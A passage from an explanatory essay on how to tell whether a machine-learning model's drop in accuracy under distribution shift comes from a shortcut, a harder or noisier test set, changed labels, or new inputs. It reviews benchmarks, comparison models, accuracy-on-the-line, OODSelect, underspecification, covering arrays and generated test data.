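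Two models with the same starting point and training data would probably share some mistakes, so not all of this difference comes from the shortcut. But a remedy based on the same idea raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. Li and colleagues gave more weight in training to examples that the text-only model got wrong.

### Consistency on easy questions

A researcher with no access to the training data can still ask a question several times and in several versions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the look of a picture but require the same skill. A variant's correct answer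 may differ from the original's.

Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times, the estimated chance that four answers to that question would all be right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the family's score, the chance that all 16 answers are right. The measure is strict. If a model makes a single mistake in its 24 answers to a family, the question concerned scores 5/15, and so the whole family scores only 33%.

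The five most consistent models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but their average family score was 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Small differences between models on single tries were larger in family scores. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind in family score.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had answered incorrectly, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, as tests drawn from user traffic might. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent than models, because nobody tested people on the variants. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores.

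Some of the results suggest that the models' inconsistency comes from relying on incidental features. When one of the 12 most consistent models made mistakes in a family of four questions, they were usually all on one question, so the model usually had the skill but did not apply it to every version. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The 18 models together gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant, but only 11 on the other three questions combined. Something about the variant misled them, even though all four questions were meant to require the same reasoning.

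But the variant may have been harder to see. Using an AI model as a judge, Kelly and colleagues estimated that 73% of wrong answers were errors in visual perception. Partly hidden objects were a recurring problem. If a new layout hides one key behind another, a model may miscount the keys without using any spurious cue. Chance also plays a part, since about half of the shortfall in family scores came from models getting the same question right on some tries and wrong on others.

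The clearest signs of a shortcut are in a smaller group, about 8% of wrong answers, where the model either accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed the key condition. A model that always gives the textbook solution is consistent, and its answers are correct as long as the riddle is unchanged.

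## When a drop in accuracy shows a shortcut

On a shifted test, a model may lose accuracy even though it relies on no shortcut, or keep its accuracy even though it relies on one. According to *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023), people in language research generally attribute lower scores on new datasets to "out-of-distribution" effects. The paper borrows a distinction from medicine, where a trial has internal validity if it correctly measures cause and effect among its own participants, and external validity if the result carries over to other people. A model can similarly lack internal validity. In relation extraction, which means working out how two things named in a text are connected, the distance between the two names can predict the answer, and a model that uses this distance is already faulty on the original data.

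### Other causes of a drop

Accuracy can fall because the new examples are harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that locates wheat heads in photographs of fields and is trained on images from Europe and tested on images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder for any model to tell apart. Noisier labels also lower measured accuracy. If 10% of the labels in a new test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%.

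The relation between input and label, P(Y|X), may also change. In the DNA task that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS, proteins form different complexes in different cell types, so the same stretch of DNA can bind a protein in one cell type but not another. Or the new data may contain things that were absent from the training data, such as bars of dish soap when the classifier was trained on bottles.

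Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tried to measure how much harder images contribute. They trained a group of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on three other collections with the same classes. Accuracy was 83% on CIFAR-10's own test set and 71%, 69% and 57% on the others. For each image, they averaged the networks' predicted probabilities and computed the entropy

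s = −Σ pⱼ · ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the average probability of class j. The entropy is 0 when all the networks are certain of the same class, and about 2.3 when they spread their probability evenly over the ten classes. The image's "confusion score" is this entropy averaged over the course of training. It averaged 0.36 on CIFAR-10's test set and between 0.54 and 0.64 on the other three. Most of the lost accuracy came from images with high scores, such as planes without visible wings or tail.

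When the networks misclassified images with low scores, however, they agreed on a wrong class. Sometimes the image's label was wrong. In other cases the networks had probably used a shortcut, such as the sea background that some planes share with ships.

The confusion score doesn't cleanly separate difficulty from shortcuts, because it measures how difficult an image is for these networks, not for people. A plane against an unusual background might confuse them because they rely on blue sky to recognize planes. Şimşek and colleagues found that many confusing images had features linked to several classes, such as a white background, which is common among cars, ships, birds and deer.

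### Training a comparison model

Researchers can check whether the new data are simply harder by training a second model on data from the new domain and testing both models on the same examples from that domain. If the second model also does badly, the examples may be hard or their labels noisy. If it does well, the task can be learned in that domain, and the original model lacked something the new training data supplied.

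The usual gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance compares a model's scores on two different sets of examples. Koh and colleagues therefore argue that ID performance should, where possible, be measured on the same test data as OOD performance. They describe five ways to measure ID performance.

| Comparison | Training data | Test data | Main weakness | Where WILDS uses it |
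|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New domains | New domains | Needs as many labeled examples from the new domains as the original training set has | Nowhere |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and new domains | New domains | The model has to fit both, which may lower its score | Wheat, cells, satellite images |
| Train-to-train | Original domains | Original domains | The new domains may be harder | Camera traps, tissue slides, program code |
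| Average | All groups | All groups, averaged | The worst group may be harder | Comments, product reviews |
| Random split | A random part of all the data | Another random part | The test examples differ from those in the shifted test | Molecules |

For wheat, the mixed-to-test model beat the original one by 13.7 points on images from the new countries. Dense planting can't explain that gap, because both models were tested on the same images. Train-to-train comparisons are less risky when researchers have assigned many domains to training and test at random, as with the camera traps and the 8,421 code repositories, because the two sets should then be about equally hard. A single held-out hospital may be harder or easier than the others, so moving one of the fifth hospital's slides into the training data was a useful extra check.

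Even if the comparison model scores well, the original model may have failed because of a shortcut, unfamiliar content or a changed P(Y|X). The comparison can also make that failure look larger than it is. The comparison model may have learned a shortcut that works in the new domain, such as how that hospital marks certain X-rays, and its score would then be higher than a model could reach without shortcuts.

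### The police-stop data

In the New York police-stop data, a comparison model ruled out an attractive explanation. Koh and colleagues oppose the stop-and-frisk policy and any machine-learning version of it, and used the data as a realistic example of problems in policing. After filtering, the data contained 506,283 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and officers found one in 3.5% of them. The model predicted who was carrying a weapon from 29 facts that an officer could observe beforehand, such as whether a radio call had prompted the stop.

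The researchers trained the model on pedestrian stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012. They set its threshold so that it found 60% of the weapons. Precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon, was lowest for Black and Hispanic pedestrians.

These results probably don't come from the model learning rules that suited White pedestrians and misapplying them to others. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, so the model had plenty of training data on them. Koh and colleagues also tested the idea by training one model on 155,929 stops of Black pedestrians and another on the same number of stops drawn from everyone. They did the same with 69,129 stops in the Bronx, the borough with the worst results. Training on the affected group alone hardly changed its precision. Precision should have risen if the problem were a rule that worked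 for others but failed for this group, because a model trained only on this group shouldn't have learned that rule.

Koh and colleagues suggest that the data were noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing. Among the people police stopped on this suspicion, white people were five times as likely as Black people to have a weapon, and that difference alone can produce a large gap in precision. Suppose that 15% of the people stopped in one group and 3% in another are armed, and that a model flags 60% of the armed people and 10% of the unarmed people in both. Per 1,000 stops, it flags 90 armed and 85 unarmed people in the first group, for a precision of 51%, and 18 armed and 97 unarmed people in the second, for a precision of 16%. The model's error rates are the same in both groups, and precision differs only because a larger share of the people officers stopped in the second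 group were unarmed.

### Splitting a drop into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a drop in accuracy into parts due to changes in P(X) and a part due to a change in P(Y|X). P(Y|X) can be compared only for inputs that occur in both domains, so they define a shared distribution S, which gives weight to inputs that are reasonably common in both.

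Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected loss on input x if the label follows the relation in P, and R_Q(x) its expected loss if the label follows the relation in Q. Then

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The three brackets have different meanings:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] is the loss from a shift toward familiar but harder inputs.
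- E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P] is the loss from changed labels on the same inputs.
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] is the loss from inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Suppose a model's error rate is 10% in training conditions and 30% in the new domain. On inputs that occur in both, its error rate is 14% with the old relation between inputs and labels and 19% with the new one. Of the 20-point rise, 4 points (10% to 14%) then come from harder inputs of a familiar kind, 5 (14% to 19%) from the changed relation between inputs and labels, and 11 (19% to 30%) from new kinds of input.

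Such a result can guide repairs. If changed labels cause most of the loss, more unlabeled images from the new domain won't help much, but new labels or an extra input that explains the change might. But none of the three parts isolates the loss caused by shortcuts. A cow on a beach is a rare input with an unchanged label, so the loss from a background shortcut is counted as loss from new inputs, along with the loss from breeds of cattle missing from the training data. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) also splits error into components, because a single score on new domains doesn't show which factors contributed to it.

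### Steady accuracy despite a shortcut

The opposite error is to conclude from a good score on shifted data that a model uses no shortcut. Suppose a core feature gives the right answer for 85% of examples in every setting, and a shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of training examples. One model uses only the core feature, and another uses only the shortcut.

| Agreement between shortcut and label in the test | Core-only model | Shortcut-only model | Which ranks first |
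|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 85% | 95% | Shortcut-only |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | Shortcut-only |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | Core-only |
| 10% | 85% | 10% | Core-only |

A shift to 90% agreement lowers the shortcut model's accuracy by only 5 points, and it still ranks first. It loses first place only when agreement falls below 85%, the accuracy of the core feature. A developer who picked the most accurate model under a milder shift would pick the one that fails when the link between shortcut and label reverses.

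Standard training would also favor the shortcut model. If the two features err independently, the shortcut is right in about 77% of the training examples where they disagree. The most accurate rule therefore follows the shortcut whenever they disagree, which means ignoring the core feature.

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits that researchers colored so that color is linked to the label. The link is strong in one domain (+90%), slightly weaker in another (+80%) and reversed in a third (−90%). *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that existing training methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains but did poorly in the reversed one, so testing on only the first two would have shown little sign of a problem. The paper also reports that adding a domain with a −80% link made the gap between the worst domain and the typical one much smaller, while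 adding one with a +70% link left it large.

A smaller drop is not always a good sign either. On the code-completion task in WILDS, a model with standard training correctly predicted 75.4% of class and method names in familiar projects and 67.9% in new ones, a loss of 7.5 points. A model trained with IRM lost only 3.0 points, but it was less accurate in both familiar projects (67.3%) and new ones (64.3%).

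### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data. This pattern, which effective robustness takes as its baseline, held for a wide range of models and shifts, including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap photographs. Many researchers took it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice, because a model that gained ID accuracy from a shortcut should lose that gain on shifted data.

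A shortcut can still produce a rising line if the test weakens it only slightly, as the worked example shows. Suppose that a model follows the shortcut on a random fraction k of the examples and the core feature on the rest. Its accuracy is 85 + 10k percent on ordinary test data and 85 + 5k percent on a test where the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. Models that use the shortcut more do better on both tests, so plotting one accuracy against the other gives a rising line. At 50% agreement, accuracy is 85 − 35k percent, and the line slopes downward.

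Researchers in domain generalization have proposed many training methods meant to find rules that hold in every domain. Comparisons of these methods had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing the final model, a choice that is not trivial without labeled data from the new domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) standardized the comparisons in a testbed called DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine training methods. In this testbed, carefully implemented standard training did as well as the best specialized methods.

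Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, still found no clear evidence that the special methods beat standard training across the usual benchmarks. Scores have since risen a lot, but *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that the reason may be stronger pretraining on web data rather than better methods.

The special methods may not remove shortcuts, or they may remove them without scoring higher on the benchmarks. At 90% agreement in the worked example, a method that fully removed the shortcut would lower accuracy from 90% to 85% and look like a failure.

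In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found real datasets on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. They used a more diverse selection of models than earlier studies had. They argue that the pattern is usually missed because researchers compare models trained in much the same way. If all of these models rely on the shortcut to a similar degree, they differ mainly in general quality, and the better ones do better on both ID and OOD data. The trade-off becomes visible only when the sample also contains models that give up some ID accuracy by using other features. The common practice of choosing models by ID accuracy would discard these models.

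### Benchmarks that change the correlation too little

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that they are intended to test robustness to spurious correlations but don't shift those correlations in a way that harms the models using them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation must either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio in the new domain.

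How much is sufficient? Take an invented case with two measurements, one core and one spurious. In training, each averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A model that uses only the core measurement is right with probability Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A model that adds the two measurements is right with probability Φ(√2), or 92%. Now multiply the averages of the spurious measurement by a in the new domain and leave its noise alone. The model that adds both is then right with probability

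Φ((1 + a)/√2),

which falls below 84% only when a is less than about 0.41. If the spurious signal loses half its strength, the model that uses it still wins, with 86%. The link doesn't have to reverse, but it has to lose well over half its strength. The threshold would differ with other features, which is why nobody can read it off from a description of the data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading benchmarks, including datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that only a few passed, while most still showed accuracy on the line. Colored MNIST's reversed domain meets the condition by construction. For real data, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change which features go together. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also found spurious correlations in Civil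 Comments, the source of the toxicity task in WILDS. However, whether a dataset passes can depend on how researchers split it. In one split of Civil Comments from a later study, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.98.

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line does not satisfy the conditions and is a poor test for spurious correlations. A benchmark without the line is not necessarily a good test, because the line could be missing for another reason, such as noisy labels. A benchmark that fails as a test for shortcuts may still predict accuracy in a new place well, if the link persists there.

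Researchers disagree about what "spurious" should mean. Some would not call a correlation spurious if it helps a model on average everywhere people use the model. Others reply that an average can hide the harm the correlation does to some people.

### Searching for hidden failures

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden groups with a method called OODSelect. It works in four steps:

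1. Train many models on the original data, with different designs, starting weights and settings, and measure their ID accuracy. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
2. Run every model on every example in the shifted test set and record whether it is right.
3. Fix a number S and search for the S examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worst relative to the others.
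4. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. The search instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimize

corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ · (S − Σ sⱼ)²,

where acc_OOD(s) is each model's accuracy on the weighted examples and λ sets the penalty for selecting more or fewer than S of them. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% for the reported results.

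For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few unusual models affect it less than they would the usual Pearson correlation.

| Shifted test set | Pearson, all examples | Largest subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another institution | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
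| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, fifth hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, fourth hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says that in the X-ray result, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. That is too strong, because the examples are X-ray images rather than patients, the training data came from four collections rather than one hospital, and a correlation of −0.46 means only that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse out of distribution. For 50,000 images, or 70% of the set,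 the Pearson correlation is stronger, at −0.83.

#### Could the search find such subsets by chance?

A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a subset that reverses the ranking of two models, whatever the dataset. Suppose that model A is right on 800 of 1,000 X-rays and model B on 750. Both are right on 600, only A on 200, only B on 150 and neither on 50. Removing the 200 that only A got right leaves 800 X-rays, on which A scores 75% and B 94%. Any two models that disagree often enough would give such a result, whether or not either used a shortcut.

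The main safeguard is the test on other models. A subset chosen to make one set of models perform badly reversed the ranking of a new set, which wouldn't have happened if each model made unrelated mistakes. But the new models were often closely related to the old ones, so the researchers repeated the X-ray experiment with separate families of networks, and no design used in the search appeared in the final test. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held.

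They also compared their subsets with others of the same size:

- Random subsets kept roughly the same positive correlation as the full set, except for some very small ones.
- Subsets of the examples that most models got wrong usually had correlations near zero. Among X-rays they reached −0.44 at 7,500 images, where OODSelect reached −0.98.
- Subsets of the images least similar to the training data often had positive correlations, so unfamiliar appearance alone doesn't explain the reversal.

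Subsets of different sizes, each selected independently, also overlapped more than random ones would.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that unusual models don't drive the results, because Spearman correlations lead to the same findings. They do for the X-rays and the comments, but the Spearman correlation is positive for the largest subsets of sketches and of slides from the fifth hospital, so those two results deserve less confidence.

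Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the strongest results, but wrong labels could also produce a repeatable pattern without any shortcut. If an X-ray with a visible problem is labeled "no finding", better models are more likely to detect the problem and be marked wrong, whatever family of networks they belong to. Comparing with the hardest examples only partly addresses this, because weaker models will predict many of the wrong labels.

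Another result is some evidence against wrong labels as the explanation for the drop. When the researchers tested general vision-language models without further training, those that did better on the original data also did better on the selected examples, with a correlation of 0.94 for X-rays. If most of the selected labels were wrong, better models should have scored lower on them. But these models may have trained on the same public datasets, and the researchers warn against taking the result as evidence of robustness.

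The search also doesn't identify the feature responsible. Records for the X-rays showed that other conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The mix of sexes, races and medical devices also differed. These modest differences suggest where to look, but they don't establish what the models relied on. AI models asked to describe the selected photographs gave inconsistent answers.

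### Evidence that identifies a shortcut

To attribute a drop in accuracy to a shortcut convincingly, researchers first need to name the feature they suspect the model uses. Stanford HAI describes a 2019 study of X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to treat a collapse they have already diagnosed, so a model that looks for the tube would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. Once researchers suspect the tube, they can test two specific predictions. The model should miss collapsed lungs without a tube, and it should raise false alarms when a patient has a tube for another reason.

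A low score on patients without tubes wouldn't prove that the model relies on the tube, because doctors may leave small collapses untreated, and these are harder to see. The next step is to change only the tube, for example by editing it out of some X-rays and into others. Similar edits elsewhere in the image would show whether the model is just reacting to signs of editing, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches as well as side markers. If the prediction changes with the tube while the lungs stay the same, the model is using the tube.

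To measure how much the shortcut lowers accuracy, researchers need a comparison model trained on data in which chest tubes are equally common among patients with and without collapsed lungs. Suppose the original model finds 60% of the collapses without tubes. If the comparison model finds 80% of them, they were visible enough to detect, and the original model's reliance on tubes probably explains much of the difference. If the comparison model also finds only 60%, the original model may still use tubes, but the cases without tubes are hard for another reason. Zech and colleagues used a similar design when they varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia, though they had too few cases in Indiana to measure the shortcut's effect there precisely.

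## Listing the conditions a deployed model may meet

Nobody could have designed the chest-tube test without first thinking of chest tubes. Before deployment, developers try to anticipate such things by listing the conditions a model may meet, such as new scanners, bad weather or unfamiliar ways of phrasing a request. No such list is complete, because some conditions don't exist yet when developers write it and others seem too trivial to include. For example, few people would have listed the metal token that marks a patient's side on an X-ray, although it could help a network identify the hospital.

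### Equal scores, different behavior

Gaps in the list matter more because models that do equally well under familiar conditions often perform differently under new ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with about the same in-distribution accuracy.

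They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets a network's starting weights, among other things. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million pictures, changing only the random start of the final training. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary pictures, strongly distorted pictures from ImageNet-C, and ObjectNet. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across models, in percentage points.

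| Test pictures | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 models would differ by about half a percentage point on ImageNet and about 11 percentage points on pixelated pictures. A model's accuracy under one distortion was also a poor predictor of its accuracy under another. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that passes nine tests will pass a tenth, or that old results still hold after retraining.

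The differences on ObjectNet were much smaller, though larger than chance would produce. All the ResNet-50 models did badly there, so they shared their main weakness.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a more practical setting, with ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random start of their final training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

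D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the problem in the earlier worked example, where a model had to use the shortcut to get the best in-distribution score. In an underspecified problem, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, but ordinary testing gives the developer no reason to choose it. A test under a new condition where the shortcut fails would give the developer a reason, if that condition is on the list.

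### Combinations and timing

Even a short list of conditions can produce too many combinations to test in practice. Suppose the makers of a delivery robot list eight factors, such as lighting, weather and road surface, with five values each. That makes 390,625 combinations (5⁸). Testing them all at one minute each, day and night, would take about nine months.

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values, so that rain occurs at least once with darkness, once with gravel, and so on. A table of tests that does this is a covering array. Two factors with five values each have 25 pairs of values, so no plan can use fewer than 25 tests. Twenty-five are enough for up to six factors, because one test covers a pair of values for every two factors at once. They are not enough for eight. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, give these bounds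 for eight factors with five values:

| What the plan covers | Proven lower limit | Smallest plan known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 29 tests | 33 tests |
| Every set of three values | 145 tests | 185 tests |
| Every set of four values | 675 tests | 1,245 tests |

According to the US standards agency NIST, nobody has a general formula for the size of the smallest plan. Testers used to look up the best known sizes in tables that the mathematician Charles Colbourn maintained. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the tables ended in 2025, though archived copies remain. She is turning many of the constructions into free software.

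A pairwise plan can miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as rain, darkness and gravel. Eight factors have 7,000 possible sets of three values. Each test covers 56 of them, so 33 tests cover at most 1,848, or 26%. The plan may also test a pair only once, and the model could succeed by luck. For an image classifier, a useful estimate of accuracy would require many pictures for each of the 33 combinations.

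Results from simulated robots suggest that combinations of conditions deserve attention. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests simulated robot arms on household tasks under 42 kinds of change. Five control programs succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts under one change to the task conditions, and in 87% to 99% under a change to the environment. If the two changes caused failures independently, the programs should have succeeded in roughly 63% to 87% of attempts under both, but they succeeded in only 9% to 13%.

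That result needs checking before anyone relies on it. The test has eight tasks, so solving one gives a score of 12.5%, and all five programs scored close to that. They may have all solved the same task and failed the other seven because the two changes together made those tasks impossible. The researchers reviewed by hand 1,648 tasks with a single change, and the combined tasks need the same review.

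A list of conditions also has to include when each one occurs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies 22 of its changes before the robot starts and 20 while it is working, for example by moving the target or blocking the camera. Changes during the task lowered the success rates of 17 control programs by an average of 26.5 points, and tests with changes made beforehand did not reliably predict these results. The program LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when an object's destination changed beforehand, but in only 29.2% when it changed during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came during the task, possibly because the robot had already done the part that depends most on the camera.

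Some of the failures look like shortcuts. High-scoring programs made the usual grasping movement after the researchers removed the object, and moved in nearly the same way when the instruction was meaningless. A program that had learned to repeat familiar movements would behave this way, but the researchers note that these examples don't establish that memorization was the cause.

### Expert lists and operating limits

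Makers of automated vehicles begin with an operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions in which a driving system should work, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. An ODD can shorten the list of conditions considerably. A shuttle that runs only on dry roads in daylight doesn't need to drive well in snow, as long as it detects snow and stops safely.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in a vehicle is broken but its design can't handle a situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can test and correct the known hazardous scenarios. The unknown hazardous ones can't be listed in advance, so developers have to look for them, for example by driving long distances in varied traffic, and then argue that the remaining risk is small enough.

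Experts should also consider uses that the developers did not intend. The EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and such misuse. For example, the provider of a model for sorting adult X-rays could foresee that a busy hospital department will also run children's X-rays through it.

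Experts can use technical knowledge, accident reports and experience of the work to judge which conditions are plausible, which is why Koh and colleagues consulted them for WILDS. But experts describe conditions in terms that make sense to people. A model may respond to something people have no name for, such as a slight difference in sharpness between images from two archives, and an expert has no particular reason to suspect it.

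### Searching a family of shifts

A tester can also define a whole family of shifts and let a program find the one that does most harm. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this with an existing test set. The user divides the variables into a set Z whose distribution must stay fixed, a set W whose distribution may change, and the remaining variables V. The data distribution is then

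P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z),

and the search changes only the middle factor. The user also chooses a share s of the data, and the program looks for the part of that size with the highest average loss:

R = max over h of (1/s) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)], with E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s.

Here μ(W, Z) is the model's expected loss on examples with given values of W and Z, and h(W, Z), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those examples to keep. The condition on the right keeps the same fraction of examples for every value of Z, so the distribution of Z doesn't change.

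Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of patients who had a blood test and 30% of those who didn't, and that 60% of patients in every age group had the test. Its overall error rate is 15%. Let W be whether a doctor ordered the test, Z be the patient's age, and s be one half. Of every 100 patients of a given age, the search keeps all 40 without a test and 10 with one, which raises the error rate to 25%. The age distribution stays the same, so the result describes a hospital that orders fewer tests for similar patients. When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the inputs of a real diagnostic model shift together, the worst case also had a very different age distribution, which would have obscured the effect of testing habits.

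The same search can test for a suspected shortcut if the label is in Z and the suspected feature is in W. In the earlier example with 500 cows and 500 camels, W would be the background and Z the animal. If a model used only the background and s were set to 5%, the search would select the 25 cows on sand and the 25 camels on grass, all of which the model would get wrong. A model that uses shape and makes errors equally often on both backgrounds would keep its 5% error rate.

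*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) describes the change with a formula instead of a share of the data. It adds a shift function to a parameter of the chosen conditional distribution,

η_δ(Z) = η(Z) + s(Z; δ),

where s is now the shift function and δ sets its size. For a yes-or-no variable such as a test order, η can be the log odds. In the example, lowering the log odds by 1 would reduce the testing rate from 60% to about 36% and raise the model's error rate from 15% to about 21%. A hospital can compare a testing rate of 36% with its own, which is harder to do with "the worst half of the data". The function can also make the change depend on age. The method needs a model only of the distributions that shift, but it can't find a harmful change that its formula doesn't allow.

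Both approaches require records of the variables that may shift, and neither can make up for situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department data can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

### Generating the missing examples

If the data contain no plates on grass, an image generator can supply some. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes an image dataset and a written description of a change, and returns pictures with that change that should otherwise match the dataset. For each class, the tool learns a new "word" that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce objects like those in the training pictures. The user includes this word in a prompt, for example a prompt for a photo of the object on a beach. The tool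 then uses CLIP to remove pictures that seem to lack the object or the requested change.

The learned words matter because an ordinary prompt can change more than the user intended. When the prompt used the plain word "plate", an ImageNet classifier recognized only 2% of the generated plates on grass. With the learned word, it recognized 75%, compared with 90% for plates without the grass. ImageNet's plates usually hold food, but the plain prompt produced almost only empty ones. When Vendrow and colleagues deliberately generated empty plates, accuracy was 6%.

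Most of the original failure therefore came from the missing food, and the grass had a limited effect. The classifier was probably using food as a shortcut to recognize plates. Nobody had put "empty plate" on the list of conditions, so the researchers found the shortcut only because their first test had gone wrong.

In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on a real test set of tabular data, such as medical or financial records, and use it to produce more records. A tester can, for example, generate records of people who are five years older on average, and plot the accuracy of the model being tested as the age shift grows. The tester sets only the distribution of the chosen variable. The generator fills in the other variables as they usually occur with it, so the older people will also have the incomes and illnesses typical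 of their age. The test estimates accuracy in an older population, but it doesn't isolate the effect of age as the plate test tried to isolate the effect of grass.

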